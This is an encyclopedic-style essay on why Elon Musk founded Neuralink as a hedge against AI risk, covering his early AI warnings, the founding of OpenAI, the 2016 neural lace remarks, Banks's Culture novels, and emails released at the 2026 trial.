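# Elon Musk's founding rationale for Neuralink as a hedge against AI risk

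## Brain implants and Musk's fear of AI before 2016

Neuralink is an American company that makes brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), devices that connect the brain to a computer by reading its signals or writing signals into it. Elon Musk, who also runs Tesla and SpaceX, started it in 2016 with a group of engineers and neuroscientists. Its early work has focused on implants for people with paralysis, but Musk's long-term aim has always been to keep artificial intelligence from leaving people behind. He argues that a fast enough link between brain and machine would let a person and an AI system act as one, which he calls symbiosis. On this view, the implant is a hedge, meant to reduce the damage if AI arrives that people cannot control.

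Musk's argument for Neuralink draws on the engineering of brain implants and on a worry about advanced AI. He had that worry for several years before he said anything in public about implants.

### What a brain-computer interface does

Neurons signal to one another by firing, which means producing an electrical pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second. Each pulse slightly changes the voltage in the fluid around the cell, and an electrode close enough picks up the change. Electronics amplify the signal, and software counts how often the neurons near each electrode fire in each short interval.

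Before a computer can use those counts, researchers have to calibrate the system. They ask the person to try to move a hand, or to imagine moving it, while a cursor travels across a screen, and they fit a statistical model that relates the pattern of firing to the direction of the movement. In the simplest models, the cursor's velocity is a weighted sum of the firing rates, and calibration finds the weights. After that, when the person attempts the movement, software called a decoder moves the cursor. Some devices can also pass small currents through the electrodes to make nearby neurons fire, which is called stimulation.

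By 2016 the brain implants in research trials had at most a few hundred electrodes, while the human brain has some 86 billion neurons. People with paralysis had used them to steer a cursor, type slowly and move a robotic arm. Cochlear implants, which stimulate the auditory nerve through about twenty electrodes, had given some hearing to hundreds of thousands of deaf people.

Musk's case for going much further is about speed, and it uses two terms from information theory. A bit is the amount of information in a choice between two equally likely options. A choice among N equally likely options carries log₂ N bits, so a person who picks one of 32 equally likely symbols on a screen conveys log₂ 32 = 5 bits. Bandwidth, as Musk uses the word, is the amount of information that passes through a channel per second. (Engineers also use it for a range of frequencies.) If the person makes one correct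 pick every two seconds, the bandwidth of the link is 2.5 bits per second, and mistakes lower the figure. Bandwidth doesn't measure whether the message was worth sending or who decided to send it.

### The warnings of 2014 and the quarrel with Larry Page

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. The fear is that someone will build a superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it, and that people will then be unable to correct or stop it.

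Musk seems to have taken up this fear in 2012 from Demis Hassabis, co-founder of DeepMind, a London AI company that was trying to build such a machine. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), an extract from Isaacson's biography of Musk, describes a visit Hassabis made to SpaceX. Musk explained that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness if a war or an asteroid destroyed civilisation on Earth. Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of threats. Musk thought about it in silence for almost a minute, and soon afterwards invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work. He gave much the same reason in public in June 2014, when he told CNBC that he invested in AI companies to "keep an eye on" the field, as quoted in The Conversation.

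His warnings became much stronger in August 2014, when he tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Digital Trends' *Elon Musk thinks we should insert 'neural laces' into our brains* (2016) later mentioned the tweet alongside his first public comments on implants. His best-known warning came on 24 October, at an aerospace conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), when an audience member asked about AI, Musk answered that it was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat". In a fuller account from CSER, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, Musk also said he was increasingly inclined to favour regulatory oversight, "maybe at the national and international level", and compared AI developers to the man in the story who is sure he can control the demon he has summoned.

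Musk also worried about Google in particular. When he heard at the end of 2013 that Google meant to buy DeepMind, he and the investor Luke Nosek tried to raise the money to prevent it. According to Isaacson, Musk told Hassabis over Skype that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry", meaning Larry Page, Google's co-founder and Musk's friend of more than ten years. The attempt failed, and Google announced the purchase in January 2014. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) puts the price at $650 million.

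Musk distrusted Page on this subject because they disagreed about whether it would be a loss if machines replaced humans. They argued about this at one of Musk's birthday parties in Napa Valley. In Isaacson's version, Page asked why it should matter if machines surpassed people in intelligence or even consciousness, since that would only be the next stage of evolution. Musk replied that human consciousness was a precious flicker of light in the universe. Page called him a "speciesist", someone biased towards his own species. Fortune (2023) reported Musk's recollection that Page "did not care about AI safety, or at least at the time he didn't".

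Metz and colleagues, who spoke to two of the guests, report that Page predicted at the party that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would then compete for resources until the best won. Musk answered that in that case humanity was doomed. Page therefore brought the idea of a merger into the quarrel, as part of a future that Musk found appalling. Musk could later propose a merger without contradicting himself, because he meant it as a way for people to keep their place, and Page was apparently not much concerned whether they kept it. But Page's prediction does show that a merger does not in itself protect people, and that much depends on what survives it.

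The sources disagree about when the quarrel happened. Isaacson puts it at the 2013 party, before the sale of DeepMind. Metz and colleagues put it in July 2015. Musk also gave the year as 2015 when he testified in court in 2026 that OpenAI exists because Page insulted him, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. The later date has more support, but it fits badly with Musk's claim that the insult led to OpenAI, because he had already agreed to the plan for OpenAI by July 2015.

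### Three responses, and the one OpenAI represented

Someone who shares Musk's fear can respond in at least three ways: slow AI down, build it more safely, or join people to it. Slowing AI down depends on governments or on restraint among competitors. Building it more safely depends on careful developers solving alignment, and probably on their building very powerful AI before careless developers do. Joining people to AI is meant to change the position of those who will have to live with very powerful systems, on the assumption that such systems will come regardless.

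In 2014 and 2015 Musk tried the first two. His call at MIT for regulatory oversight was part of the effort to slow AI down, or at least restrain it, and he repeated it to President Obama in a private meeting in May 2015. Isaacson quotes him as saying that Obama "got it" but was not going to act. Musk's later legal complaint against OpenAI, republished by HackerNoon, alleges that Sam Altman, then head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, asked him in March 2015 to help with an open letter urging the US government to regulate AI. The complaint is one party's account, but the emails from that summer do mention such a letter.

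Musk also funded safety research, giving $10 million in January 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, for a worldwide research programme. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) describes the aim as AI systems that are robust, beneficial and "doing what we want them to do".

OpenAI grew out of the belief that slowing AI down would not work. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects, in order, the emails made public through Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. On 24 June he sent an outline for a new laboratory that would create the first general AI and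 use it for "individual empowerment", which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". Safety would be "a first-class requirement". The letter on regulation could wait until the laboratory was under way, and Altman was happy to leave Musk's name off it. Musk replied "Agree on all" that evening.

The outline contains two ideas about safety. The first is that the builders should take care. In November, Altman proposed writing this into the bylaws by requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. The second, which Musk cared about a great deal, is that no single owner should hold the power of AI. On 8 December, Musk sent Altman draft opening paragraphs for the public announcement, in which he described the company's underlying philosophy as spreading AI "as broadly as possible as an extension of all individual human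 wills", so that power would not become overly concentrated.

The announcement followed on 11 December 2015, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledges from a group of donors. OpenAI (2015) kept Musk's phrase about individual human wills. The version now on its website also says that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", but the original had "as is possible safely". That wording appears in the copy that the Future of Life Institute published the same day, in Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015), and in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). By including "safely", OpenAI acknowledged that wide distribution and safety might conflict.

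On 2 January 2016, a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court documents emailed Musk that giving AI away would not solve the safety problem and might well increase the danger. The correspondent cited a blog post on what would happen if AI improved very suddenly and an unsafe system were easier to build than a safe one. In that case, publishing everything would help whoever had the most hardware and the fewest scruples. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, answered that it would make sense to be less open as the technology came closer, and that "open" meant sharing the benefits of AI rather than the science. Musk replied "Yup".

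That answer deals with the timing of publication, but not with the deeper question of whether spreading AI among many people makes it safer. Spreading it is a remedy for misuse by an owner. Greg Brockman, another founder, argued in a March 2016 email that many agents of about the same capability could keep any one bad actor in check. But if a system pursues goals nobody intended, it is not obvious that having many owners helps, since none of them controls it. Hassabis had a similar fear but had drawn the opposite conclusion. According to a *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, a history of DeepMind, he hoped to bring the best developers together in a single team and regarded the founding of OpenAI as a betrayal.

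Musk still worried about AI after co-founding OpenAI. In an email of 19 February 2016, which OpenAI (2024) released, he estimated that DeepMind's chance of "creating a deep mind" would probably pass 10 per cent within two to three years. Three days later he wrote to Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and complained of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". If he thought OpenAI might well lose to DeepMind, he had some reason to want a fallback.

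### Older ideas of joining people to computers

None of the published emails from 2015 mentions a brain implant. The link between OpenAI and Neuralink comes from Isaacson, who writes that Musk wanted to tie AI systems closely to humans, as an extension of the will of individuals, and that this became one of the rationales for Neuralink. OpenAI's announcement used nearly the same phrase about individual will to describe who should be able to use AI, but for an implant, the phrase would have to describe a physical connection through which a person's intentions governed what the AI did.

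The physicist Stephen Hawking proposed such a connection as a defence before Musk did. In 2001 he told the German magazine *Focus* that computers might develop intelligence and take over. Kurzweil (2001), in *Response to Stephen Hawking*, quotes Hawking's remedy as "a direct connection between brain and computer", so that artificial brains would contribute to human intelligence rather than oppose it. A page titled *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over* disputes the press reports of the interview, but in its corrected wording Hawking still calls urgently for direct connections to the brain.

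The idea of a close partnership between people and computers is older still, and it did not begin as a defence against AI. J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist and one of the founders of interactive computing, borrowed the word "symbiosis" from biology to describe it. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, hoped that brains and computers would soon be "coupled together very tightly". He had recorded his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by looking things up, converting figures and plotting graphs. A computer could do that work while the person set the goals and judged the results. Licklider even anticipated Musk's complaint about bandwidth, calling people "noisy, narrow-band devices", but the improvements he asked for were all outside the skull, in shared computer time, memory, programming languages and input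 and output equipment. He was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. He valued symbiosis for the interim, which might last 10 years or 500 and ought to be the most creative period in human history. People would set the goals "at least in the early years". An implant meant as protection against AI has to keep human goals in charge after that interim, when computers no longer need a human partner to think well.

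## The 2016 Code Conference: neural lace and the "house cat" comparison

On 1 June 2016, the journalists Kara Swisher and Walt Mossberg interviewed Musk on stage for more than an hour at the Code Conference, a gathering of technology executives held that year in Rancho Palos Verdes, California. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk shares views on tech, cars, and life during Code Conference*, they began with SpaceX's recent landing of a reusable rocket on a barge. When they got to AI, Musk made the case for a brain implant, apparently for the first time in public. OpenAI was less than six months old at the time.

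Musk Wiki's *Code Conference (2016)* notes that Recode, the news site that ran the conference, published a video of the interview but no official transcript. Most people therefore encountered the argument through short press quotations. These vary a little, and one of the differences bears on how far Musk committed himself.

### People as pets and as cyborgs

Musk started from the gap he expected to open between people and machines. He said people would be "left behind by a lot" at "any rate of advancement in AI", and would be so much less intelligent than the best AI that they would in effect be pets, "like a house cat". The Journal's *Tech billionaire believes robots will reduce us to the role of a 'house cat'* adds that Musk considered this the "benign scenario".

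In the same interview, Musk used this form of argument to conclude that people are almost certainly living in a computer simulation. BioEdge's *Unless we act quickly, humans will be house pets to robots* quotes the passage at length. He argued that games had gone from Pong to photorealism in forty years, so with "any rate of improvement at all" they would one day look just like reality. This would hold even if progress slowed a thousandfold, he reasoned, because ten thousand years is nothing in evolutionary terms.

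This is a reasonable way to argue that something will happen eventually, provided that progress doesn't hit a ceiling. Suppose human ability stays fixed at H, machine ability is now M, and machines gain r each year. They catch up after (H − M)/r years, which is finite however small r is. (If each year's gain is half the previous year's, the total never exceeds 2r, and the machines may never catch up.) But the wait could be ten years or ten thousand. An implant is a hedge only if people have it before they need it, so Musk's case depends on how fast AI and implants each improve, and "any rate" specifies neither speed. AI has since advanced so quickly that the slow cases hardly matter, which makes the pace of implants the greater worry.

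Musk then argued that people had already partly merged with machines. "We're already a cyborg," he said. He said everyone has a partial digital version of themselves in their emails and social media, and a phone gives its owner "superpowers" such as answering any question, video calling anyone or messaging millions of people at once. He thought the weak point was the connection between people and their digital selves and devices. Digital Trends quotes him as saying that people are "I/O bound – particularly output bound", where I/O means input and output. A person can take in a whole scene at a glance but can get ideas out only by talking, typing or some other movement.

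"I don't love the idea of being a house cat," Musk said, and he proposed adding "an AI layer". He described the mind as already having two layers, the limbic system and the cortex. The limbic system is a group of structures deep in the brain involved in emotion, motivation and memory. The cortex is the folded outer sheet, which handles most language, planning and reasoning. A digital layer would sit above the cortex and work "symbiotically" with the rest of the person, as the cortex does with the limbic system.

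This simplifies the neuroscience, but it shows how Musk could picture a far more capable AI as something other than a rival. The cortex can do much that the limbic system can't, yet much of its activity serves the limbic system's drives, and nobody thinks of the limbic system as the cortex's pet. In the 2017 essay, Musk made this digital tertiary layer the centre of his case.

On stage, Musk was less clear about what the implant would connect people to. Musk Wiki quotes him as saying that with a "high bandwidth neural interface with your digital self", "you're no longer a house cat". The digital self he had just described was a collection of emails and posts, and faster access to those wouldn't make anyone more intelligent. To close a gap in intelligence, the implant would have to connect people to an AI, and then it would matter who built that AI and what it had been trained to do. Musk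 used "digital self" and "AI layer" interchangeably. They might become the same thing, but only if someone first builds an AI that acts faithfully for one person.

Musk said the device would have to reach the neurons of the cortex directly, but that surgeons might manage this without "chopping your skull off", according to Business Insider's *Elon Musk calls for brain computers to avoid becoming pets to AI*. He said they could insert it through the jugular vein, because arteries and veins already provide a route to all the neurons.

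Musk knew of no company working on such a device. "Somebody's got to do it," he said, and according to Digital Trends he added that if nobody did, "I think I should do it". BioEdge's version is more guarded. In it, Musk says "I'm not saying I will" before the conditional offer, which includes the word "probably". He also hedged the proposal, calling it one of the solutions that seemed "maybe the best". Three days later he was firmer. In a tweet reproduced in ScienceAlert's *Elon Musk says we're going to need brain implants*, he called creating a neural lace "the thing that really matters for humanity to achieve symbiosis with machines".

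### Neural lace in the Culture novels

Musk took the term "neural lace" from Iain M. Banks, a Scottish novelist who died in 2013. Banks set a series of science-fiction novels in the Culture, a vast interstellar society with no money and no need to work. Its citizens live on ships and artificial worlds run by AI systems called Minds. The Daily Critic's notebook's *The novelist who inspired Elon Musk* (2017) describes Minds as being to people roughly what people are to ants. According to the same piece, a person receives the lace when young, and it grows into and around the brain. It then works like a much better wireless connection, through which the person can communicate with the AIs that run everything.

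So the lace is a means of communication. Even with it, the people of the Culture are far less capable than the Minds. They are safe because the Minds are kind to them. By convention, whoever builds a Mind makes it care about human beings, which in AI safety terms means that the Culture solved alignment. Its citizens' freedoms depend on the same goodwill. A Mind could read a person's thoughts at any time, but a strong taboo among the Minds prevents this.

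Banks was well aware of the problem. Enemies of the Culture in the novels sneer that its humans are pets or parasites, and The Daily Critic's notebook finds him "teasingly unclear" on whether they are anything more. He does offer some good answers on the humans' behalf. The Minds consult a few people with an exceptional gift for reasoning. They also send human agents on missions with wide freedom to act, and these agents often overrule their AI colleagues and turn out to be right. But none of this depends on the lace, and on an unkind reading the Culture's citizens are still house cats even though they have neural laces.

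That is awkward for Musk, because the prospect of protection attracted him to the idea. Isaacson's biography reports him as saying that when he first read Banks, it struck him that neural lace might have a chance of protecting people from AI. The Guardian's *The big idea* (2025) likewise describes Neuralink as directly inspired by the lace. Musk almost certainly knows that AIs run the Culture, because his acquaintance with the books is more than casual. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) notes that he has recommended two of the novels, named his family office after one of them, *Excession*, and called himself a "utopian anarchist" of the kind Banks described.

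The most charitable explanation is that Musk borrowed the device and changed what it connects to. The lace in Banks's novels connects a person to an independent AI with its own name and wishes, whereas the AI in Musk's proposal is a layer of the user's own mind. If that change can be made to work, it might well protect people in a way that Banks's lace doesn't. But the protection would come entirely from the change, and the novels don't show how it would work.

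Boucher and McAvan have a broader complaint about technology leaders who admire Banks. They argue that his novels make it seem normal for superintelligent systems to govern on people's behalf, and so flatter a future with little democracy. This is a literary reading, so it can't establish what Musk thought. It probably fits Demis Hassabis better than Musk, who wanted to avoid living as the well-treated dependant of a superior machine. Boucher and McAvan quote Hassabis, whose warning in 2012 first made Musk worry about AI, as calling the Culture "the best picture of a post-AGI future". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches human ability in all areas.)

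### The mesh in Charles Lieber's laboratory

Several reporters looking for a real neural lace found the same one, an electronic mesh that Charles Lieber, a chemist at Harvard, and his colleagues had described in 2015. The mesh was thin and flexible enough to inject with a syringe. When BioEdge wrote that a neural lace could be "injected into the bloodstream", it confused Lieber's method with Musk's suggestion of going through the blood vessels. Lieber's group had injected their mesh directly into brain tissue.

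Lieber explained the work in an interview for Nautilus' *Will This “Neural Lace” Brain Implant Help Us Compete with AI?* (2016). Ordinary implants are stiff and the brain is soft, so they move differently when the head moves, which damages cells. The implants are also large enough for the body to recognise as foreign and attack. Lieber wanted an implant that would seem to the surrounding cells much like the brain's own network.

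His group makes the mesh on a silicon wafer. They first lay down a coating, then a layer of polymer, fine metal lines, and a second layer of polymer that seals the metal everywhere except at the recording points. They then dissolve the coating to free the mesh and draw it into a syringe. In the brain, the mesh settles into a rough cylinder, and over time tissue grows back through its holes and fills the space the needle opened.

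By August 2016 the group had shown that the mesh could record from neurons in mice for at least eight months. Lieber said it provoked no immune response, which he called "unheard of". This was real progress, since an implant that slowly damages the tissue around it can't serve as a lifelong extension of the mind.

The injected mesh was still a long way from what Musk had described. Lieber agreed with his interviewer that the brain grows through the mesh much as it does in Banks's fiction, but Banks's lace spreads through the whole brain by itself, while an injected mesh can record only from neurons close to where it is injected. The experiments, done in mice, showed that electrodes could record from neurons for months without harming them. They did not show whether a person could get ideas out faster that way than by typing.

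Lieber said he thought Musk's idea was "a good thing" and that he wouldn't mind an extra terabyte of memory. But when the interviewer asked how a neural lace could begin to even things up between people and AI, he talked about ageing. He said the mesh could follow individual neurons as they changed with age and might stimulate circuits that had slowed down, so that they worked as they had when the person was 30 or 50. His laboratory was more interested in this because it was "a much more tractable problem". It differs from Musk's problem because making a 70-year-old's brain work as it had at 30 would only return it to the normal human level, which Musk expected AI to far surpass.

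### Two fears and one implant

Musk had already compared people to pets in 2015, when someone asked him how humans might relate to superintelligent machines and he answered that "we'll be like a pet labrador if we're lucky". In 2016 he said people would be like house cats in the "benign scenario", and in the 2017 essay he called being a house cat "a good outcome". In all three remarks, becoming a pet is what happens if things go well. Yet at the Code Conference he offered the implant as the way to avoid becoming a pet, even in the benign scenario.

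In the bad outcome, an AI that is hostile or indifferent to people does them serious harm. Musk certainly feared that too. According to Isaacson, he argued in the 2013 quarrel with Larry Page that AI systems without safeguards might make the human species "irrelevant or even extinct". Irrelevance and extinction are separate fears that call for different remedies. Under a kind AI, people would stay alive and comfortable but stop mattering, while a hostile or indifferent one would be dangerous because its greater ability would let it do what it likes.

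Irrelevance comes from a difference in ability, so an implant that made people more able would at least reduce it. But the house cat is an odd comparison for someone who thinks the obstacle is slow output. A cat that could send its owner a thousand clear requests a second would probably be better fed, but it still couldn't understand a conversation about moving house or have a say in the decision. Musk does seem to have recognised the need for better understanding, since he asked for a layer of AI as well as a faster connection.

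Even with the AI layer, the person might not matter again. If the digital layer does nearly all the thinking, other people and AI systems have a reason to deal with the combination only as long as the human part contributes something the AI lacks. Licklider had expected computers to eventually stop needing human help. The human part might still supply the goals, which would give the person a say even if they weren't much use. This is perhaps the best argument for the implant as an answer to irrelevance, but it requires the layer to take its goals from the person reliably, however much more intelligent it becomes.

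The implant does much less against a hostile AI. Such a system would presumably run in a data centre, pursue its own goals and not need anyone's brain. People with implants would still have the same bodies and depend on the same power grids and food supplies. Statt thought a merger might be possible in some decades, but his March 2017 article *Elon Musk’s Neuralink is not about preventing an AI apocalypse* called it "way less clear how that would prevent some sort of robot uprising". An implant that can write to the brain as well as read from it might even make matters worse by giving a hostile system access to people's brains, which the Minds in the Culture forgo only out of courtesy.

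Neural lace could help indirectly, since people with better minds might do better at alignment research or notice sooner that a system was deceiving them. But the implants would have to improve human reasoning, and arrive while there was still time to use them. If every powerful AI were an extension of some person's will, as Musk hoped, the fear of a hostile one would largely go away, though people could still use their AIs against each other. But a fast connection only carries a person's wishes to the AI. Whether the AI acts on them depends on how its developers built and trained it, which is still the alignment problem. The danger would also return if even one developer built a powerful AI that wasn't connected to a person.

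Statt concluded that Neuralink's purpose was to keep organic life from being "aggressively outpaced", and that talk of fighting off machines was a distraction. That seems about right as an account of what an implant might achieve, but it understates what Musk had promised by then.

### Dubai, February 2017

On 13 February 2017 Musk spoke at the World Government Summit in Dubai. He had already started Neuralink but didn't mention it. He said that "a closer merger of biological intelligence and digital intelligence" would probably come over time. Fortune (2017), citing CNBC, quoted him as saying the question was "mostly about bandwidth", and he again singled out output. He was now predicting something like the digital layer, which he had described in California as one possible solution to a problem.

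The Next Web's *Elon Musk is convinced we need to become machines* (2017) reports that he also described the problem differently, presenting high-bandwidth interfaces as a way to solve the "control problem and the usefulness problem". The control problem is how people can keep command of AI more capable than they are, and the usefulness problem is what purpose people have once machines do everything better. These closely match the two fears, and this time Musk offered the implant as an answer to both.

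The rest of the speech suggests that he wasn't relying on implants to control AI. The World Government Summit's *Elon Musk warns global governments about the future* (2017) reports that he urged governments to "keep a close eye on AI" for public safety, because researchers can become so absorbed in their work that they overlook its consequences. He had made the same request for oversight at MIT in 2014, and such oversight doesn't require implants.

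Musk expected automation to cause mass unemployment and thought governments would have no choice but to pay everyone a basic income. He said the "much harder challenge" was meaning, since many people get theirs from their jobs, and asked, "if there is not a need for your labour, what's the meaning?" In the summit's account, the merger comes up just after this as one possible way forward. It could restore the kind of meaning Musk had in mind only if there were work for merged people to do and employers had some reason to hire a person with an AI layer when they could use the AI alone.

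## Founding the company, 2016 to 2017: what the records show about motive

Neuralink registered in California as a "medical research" company in July 2016, within weeks of the Code Conference and about seven months before Musk spoke in Dubai. The public first heard of it on 27 March 2017, when the Wall Street Journal reported the registration and some of Musk's plans. Fortune's *Elon Musk’s New Startup Wants to Merge Human Brains With Computers* (2017) carried a Reuters summary the same day.

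The phrase "medical research" doesn't settle Musk's motive, because a founder would probably have filled in the registration form the same way whether he cared only about paralysis or only about superintelligence. The form has room for a few words about the business, and any maker of brain implants has to begin with patients, since a regulator would be very unlikely to let surgeons test a prototype on healthy people. Statt thought Neuralink understood this from the start.

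### The team and the money

Company paperwork is also a poor guide to who was in charge. Kahn and Vanian (2022), in *Inside Neuralink, Elon Musk’s mysterious brain chip startup*, report that registration forms and other documents named Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's family office, as chief executive. Former employees said Birchall had no direct role at Neuralink. Musk kept most of a chief executive's responsibilities, while Max Hodak, a 28-year-old biomedical engineer, ran the company from day to day as its president.

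Musk told the writer Tim Urban, whose essay about Neuralink appeared on Wait But Why in April 2017, that he had met more than 1,000 people to put together the founding team. The work called for neuroscience, brain surgery, microscopic electronics and experience of clinical trials, so he looked for people who had already worked in more than one field.

Urban lists seven people besides Musk. Paul Merolla had led chip design for an IBM project to build processors modelled on the brain. Vanessa Tolosa was an expert in materials that the body tolerates, and DJ Seo had designed "neural dust", tiny sensors that would sit among the neurons and send readings by ultrasound. Tim Hanson was an engineer who had taught himself much of the materials science he needed. Hodak had worked on BCIs in a leading laboratory at Duke University. Flip Sabes ran a BCI laboratory at the University of California, San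 Francisco, and Tim Gardner put implants in birds at Boston University to study their songs. Both gave up tenured posts to join. Kahn and Vanian count eight co-founders, and the eighth is evidently Ben Rapoport, a neurosurgeon who led the surgical team at first.

Musk had picked these people to build an interface. Going by Urban's descriptions, none of them came from AI safety research, and only Merolla's chips had much to do with AI. That makes sense if Musk thought the interface was the hard part and expected others to supply the AI. But it meant nobody on the founding team was an obvious choice to work out how an AI layer could reliably take its goals from its user.

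Musk planned to pay for most of this himself, according to a person briefed on the plans who spoke to the Journal. That counts a little in favour of his sincerity, because founders often inflate a company's purpose to raise money, and Musk apparently didn't need much from others at this stage. A grand purpose may still have helped him recruit.

Neuralink later took outside investment, and by January 2022 it had raised $363 million in venture funding from backers including Sam Altman and GV (formerly Google Ventures). GV's involvement is surprising because Musk had once tried to keep Google from acquiring DeepMind. GV partner Krishna Yeshwant wouldn't discuss Neuralink with Kahn and Vanian but was confident that the field as a whole would "do some good things for patients". His comment suggests that an investor could support brain implants without sharing Musk's reason for wanting them.

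### The post about existential risk

The Journal described the product as "neural lace", tiny electrodes that might one day upload and download thoughts. Musk confirmed the company's name on Twitter early the next morning, "but little else", according to WGBH's *Elon Musk Seen Targeting Human-Computer Link In New Venture* (2017). But in the post, quoted in AFP's *Musk diving into minds while reaching for Mars* (2017), he said a long piece about Neuralink would appear on Wait But Why in about a week and gave a reason for his involvement: "Difficult to dedicate the time, but existential risk is too high not to."

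The post doesn't mention AI, but AFP wrote that the risk was "likely linked" to Musk's worries about it, and this is surely right. Musk had called AI the biggest existential threat in 2014, and at the Code Conference he had argued for an implant entirely as a way to keep up with it. The other catastrophes he worried about, such as a war or an asteroid, have no obvious connection with brain implants.

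It is less clear which danger from AI Musk had in mind. "Existential" suggests extinction or something close to it, but an implant would protect people better against irrelevance than against extinction. Few readers would have noticed the difference, since much of the coverage was about enhancement. The BBC's *Elon Musk creates Neuralink brain electrode firm*, for example, said the technique could improve memory or "give humans added artificial intelligence".

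Musk also implied that the risk was serious enough to justify giving Neuralink his time, but he gave it rather little. Former employees told Kahn and Vanian that he came to the offices about once a week at first and later about twice a quarter, often for no more than a few hours. Tesla and SpaceX took up most of his working time.

Musk's hours in the office don't fully measure his involvement, because major decisions still needed his approval and he pressed hard for speed. One member of the technical staff in 2019 recalled "top-down dissatisfaction with the pace of progress". This pressure is weak evidence of his motive. Expecting dangerous AI soon would have given him good reason to hurry his engineers, but he is also known for setting impossible deadlines for his car and rocket engineers.

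### The emails released in 2026

Private messages are better evidence than a tweet, since Musk wasn't writing them to persuade the public. Several that mention Neuralink came out in the spring of 2026, when his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its founding mission went to trial. (He lost, because the jury found that he had sued too late, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported.)

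The earliest of these records is from December 2016, five months after Neuralink registered. *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, Field's running list of the trial exhibits for The Verge, describes it (Exhibit 559) as an exchange between Musk and "his Neuralink associates". Musk wrote that DeepMind was "moving very fast" and that he was concerned OpenAI was "not on a path to catch up". He thought that making OpenAI a non-profit might have been a mistake, and complained that its "sense of urgency is not as high".

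Musk had expressed much the same fear about DeepMind to Greg Brockman in February 2016. In December, though, he was confiding in people building the implant, so at least some of them knew he thought the race was going badly. The timing also fits Neuralink being a fallback, because he was losing faith in OpenAI while he was forming Neuralink.

In October 2017 Musk wrote to Rapoport about recruitment (later Exhibit 719). He told Rapoport to hire "independently or directly from OpenAI" and had "no problem" with him pitching Neuralink to its staff. Musk's relations with OpenAI were poor by then. OpenAI's founders had spent the summer arguing over who would control a proposed for-profit company, and in September Musk had told Brockman and Ilya Sutskever that he would stop funding them unless they made a firm commitment to stay. But OpenAI and Neuralink still shared office space, which Musk paid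 for until 2020, according to TechCrunch's *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman*.

When his own lawyer raised the subject at the trial, Musk said that as far as he knew Neuralink hadn't poached anyone from OpenAI (*All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, The Verge's log of the proceedings). His answer is compatible with the email, in which he only gave permission. He may not have known about every approach, because he had left daily management to Hodak.

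The choice of OpenAI as a place to recruit is limited evidence of motive. OpenAI would have been a natural place to find people to build a safe AI layer, but an ordinary BCI company also needs machine-learning researchers to write the decoder. Urban stresses this need in his essay, predicting that computers would require a big leap in machine learning before they could make sense of signals from millions of neurons. Field quotes only two sentences of the email, and neither gives a reason for the hiring.

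Together, the two emails leave little doubt that Musk was thinking about the AI race while he built Neuralink, but they aren't evidence that anyone designed the implant around AI risk. Evidence of that might be a deadline based on forecasts of AI progress, or a target bandwidth chosen because an AI partner would need it. The sentences Field quotes contain nothing of the kind.

Two later messages on Field's list are harder to reconcile with Musk's rationale. In January 2018 Musk wrote to OpenAI's leaders that without "immediate and dramatic action" everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance". The only paths he could think of were a major expansion of OpenAI, a major expansion of Tesla's AI work, or both. He didn't include Neuralink, which he had by then spent eighteen months building and which was supposed to save people from irrelevance.

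In a November 2018 email to Gabe Newell, co-founder of the games company Valve, Musk said he had lost confidence in OpenAI as a counterweight to Google and had "decided to attempt that through Tesla instead". The email, which The Verge reproduced in *Here’s how Gabe Newell and Hideo Kojima ended up*, also reported "pretty insane technical progress" at Neuralink, including about 6,000 electrodes in a monkey's brain with a decent signal. "Very trippy," he wrote. "Just like Neuromancer." *Neuromancer* is William Gibson's 1984 novel about a hacker who connects his mind directly to computer networks. Musk was clearly excited about the engineering but didn't connect it with the AI race, which he discussed a few lines later.

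It isn't surprising that these documents contain little about implants. Lawyers chose them for a dispute about OpenAI, and Musk never meant Neuralink to develop AI, as a counterweight to Google would have to. He could have regarded the implant as insurance for a later period, whoever won the race, but his emails about the race suggest that he wasn't relying on it. He wrote as though Google might win within a few years, while Neuralink was still testing its electrodes in animals, so on that timetable the implant would have come too late.

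### What drew the co-founders

According to Urban, Musk wanted people who were "totally on board with the zoomed-out mission", which Urban explains as caring more about industrial results than about publishing papers. The founders could have met that requirement without ever having worried about AI.

Hanson, who left in 2018, told Kahn and Vanian that "each of the cofounders wanted something different." He and one other cofounder leaned towards basic science, and others wanted to treat disease. Hodak thought treatment was important but hoped for a device with broad appeal. Musk saw medicine as one part of the work and the ultimate goal as closer to giving healthy people new abilities. Kahn and Vanian don't include fear of AI among the scientists' motives.

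One team member, whom Urban doesn't name, told him that science fiction had also drawn many of them into the field. Sabes told Urban that chips in the brain don't seem foreign to neuroscientists, because patients already have cochlear implants and stimulators for Parkinson's disease. To a neuroscientist, Neuralink would have looked like a better-funded continuation of existing work.

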